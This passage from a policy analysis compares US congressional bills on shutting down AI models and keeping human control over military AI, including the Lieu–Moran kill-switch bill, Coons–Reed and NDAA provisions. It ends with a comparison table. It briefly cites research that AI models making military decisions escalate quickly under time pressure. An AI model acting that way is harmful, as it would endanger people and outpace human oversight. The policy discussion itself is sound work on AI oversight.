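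Its secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Secretary of Defense, before issuing an order. A shutdown order could therefore remove a model from Maven during a war without the Pentagon's agreement. The company would have to notify users where practicable, but the notice might come only as the model stopped. Congress could fix this by requiring consultation with the Pentagon and letting the Pentagon keep control of the copies on its own networks.

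The bill is more useful against a danger that begins outside the military. The Pentagon can stop every copy of a model on its own machines and still face the same model on a company's servers. Lieu's office argues that the government lacks a proper way to deal with this, and says the Commerce Department had to use an export law awkwardly to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lieu called for passage before the end of 2026 in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), which his office published on 6 August. As of early December, there is no public sign that either chamber has passed the bill.

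### The Pentagon's objections

Neither the Pentagon nor Michael appears to have published a response to the shutdown clauses in these bills, but their more general statements about AI suggest two objections.

More reviews, tests and certificates would take time. Defense officials have warned that the military needs AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, Vincent reports, and Trump told the Pentagon in a June memorandum to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment.

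Supporters of the bills reply that control makes it easier to use AI widely. Coons' office calls human oversight the foundation for confident adoption and "not a brake" on it. Mark Beall, head of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, accepted the comparison to a brake when he endorsed the Lieu–Moran bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." The comparison works for office tools and planning software, which commanders will trust more if they can turn them off. It works less well for a ship under missile attack, because turning off the ship's defensive gun would leave it in danger, whereas a stopped car is usually safe.

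ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) has a better answer for weapons. It argues that the military needs a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions to stay effective, partly because nobody can step in once communications fail. On that view, Congress should set the minimum before a war, when the Pentagon has time to design for it. Vincent also cites research suggesting that AI models making military decisions tend to escalate quickly under time pressure. If the models now in service do the same, some of the speed that officials want would put the country in danger sooner.

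The other objection is about who can stop military AI. In the Anthropic dispute, Michael complained that a company might interrupt a lawful operation. That is a serious argument against the Lieu–Moran bill as drafted, which might require the developer of a model the military relied on to keep the ability to stop it. The argument is weak against the Coons–Reed bill, which would give the controls to the Pentagon's own operators. A statute would also be consistent with Hegseth's position that the law, not suppliers, should set the limits on military AI.

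Coons used the dispute to argue for legislation, saying in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), published by his office, that threatening companies over their safeguards would "dissuade industry from collaborating with government". A law could spare the Pentagon from negotiating the same limits with each supplier. But Anthropic wanted a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, and the Coons–Reed bill allows it with appropriate human judgment, so the two sides might still have disagreed.

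Officials could also point out that the Pentagon already has rules on human judgment and deactivation. The Coons–Reed duty mostly repeats those rules, so it would require little new work beyond proving that the controls function. That proof would take most of the added effort, and the Pentagon is likely to resist it most because it has cut its test office.

### The proposals compared

"In committee" in the last column means that no further action on the separate bill has become public.

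| Proposal | Scope | Shutdown duty | Time limit | Testing | Enforcement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coons–Reed | Autonomous weapons and other Pentagon AI, with wide exemptions | Disengage or deactivate after unintended or illegal behavior | None | DOT&E tests; reviews valid for three years | Yearly reports to Congress | In committee; largely in the Senate NDAA |
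| Senate NDAA | Autonomous weapons and related military AI | Methods to intervene or terminate; fail-safes for manual control | None reported | DOT&E tests against enemies who adapt | Congressional oversight | Approved by committee; no reported Senate passage |
| House NDAA | Defense policy in general | None reported | None reported | Central repository of test facilities | Congressional oversight | Passed by the House, 216–212 |
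| Kelly | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Intervene in or terminate force, where practicable and appropriate | None | DOT&E certification; retests after significant updates | No fielding of unsupervised weapons without certification | In committee; partly in the Senate NDAA |
| Schiff | Weapons that use AI to recommend or engage targets | Terminate and disable all functions; no new targets after lost contact | None | Senior reviews before development and fielding | Senior approval, with some exceptions | In committee |
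| Gillibrand | "High-consequence" military AI | Deactivate, override or terminate functions; fallback procedures | None | Realistic tests before deployment | Senior approval and notice to Congress | In committee |
| Beyer–Barrett–Jacobs | Force involving autonomous or AI-enabled systems, except missile defense | Name who terminates force; no technical duty | None | Second source for targets for five years | One report to Congress | In committee |
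| Banks–Gillibrand | Suppliers with AI deals of $100 million or more | None | Reports within 72 hours or seven days | None reported | Certification every 90 days | Proposed; similar section title in the Senate NDAA |
| Lieu–Moran | Large developers of the costliest AI; military use not mentioned | Stop the model, suspend access or shut it down | None for the shutdown; incident reports within 15 days | Audit after an order | Fines of up to $20 million a day | In committee |
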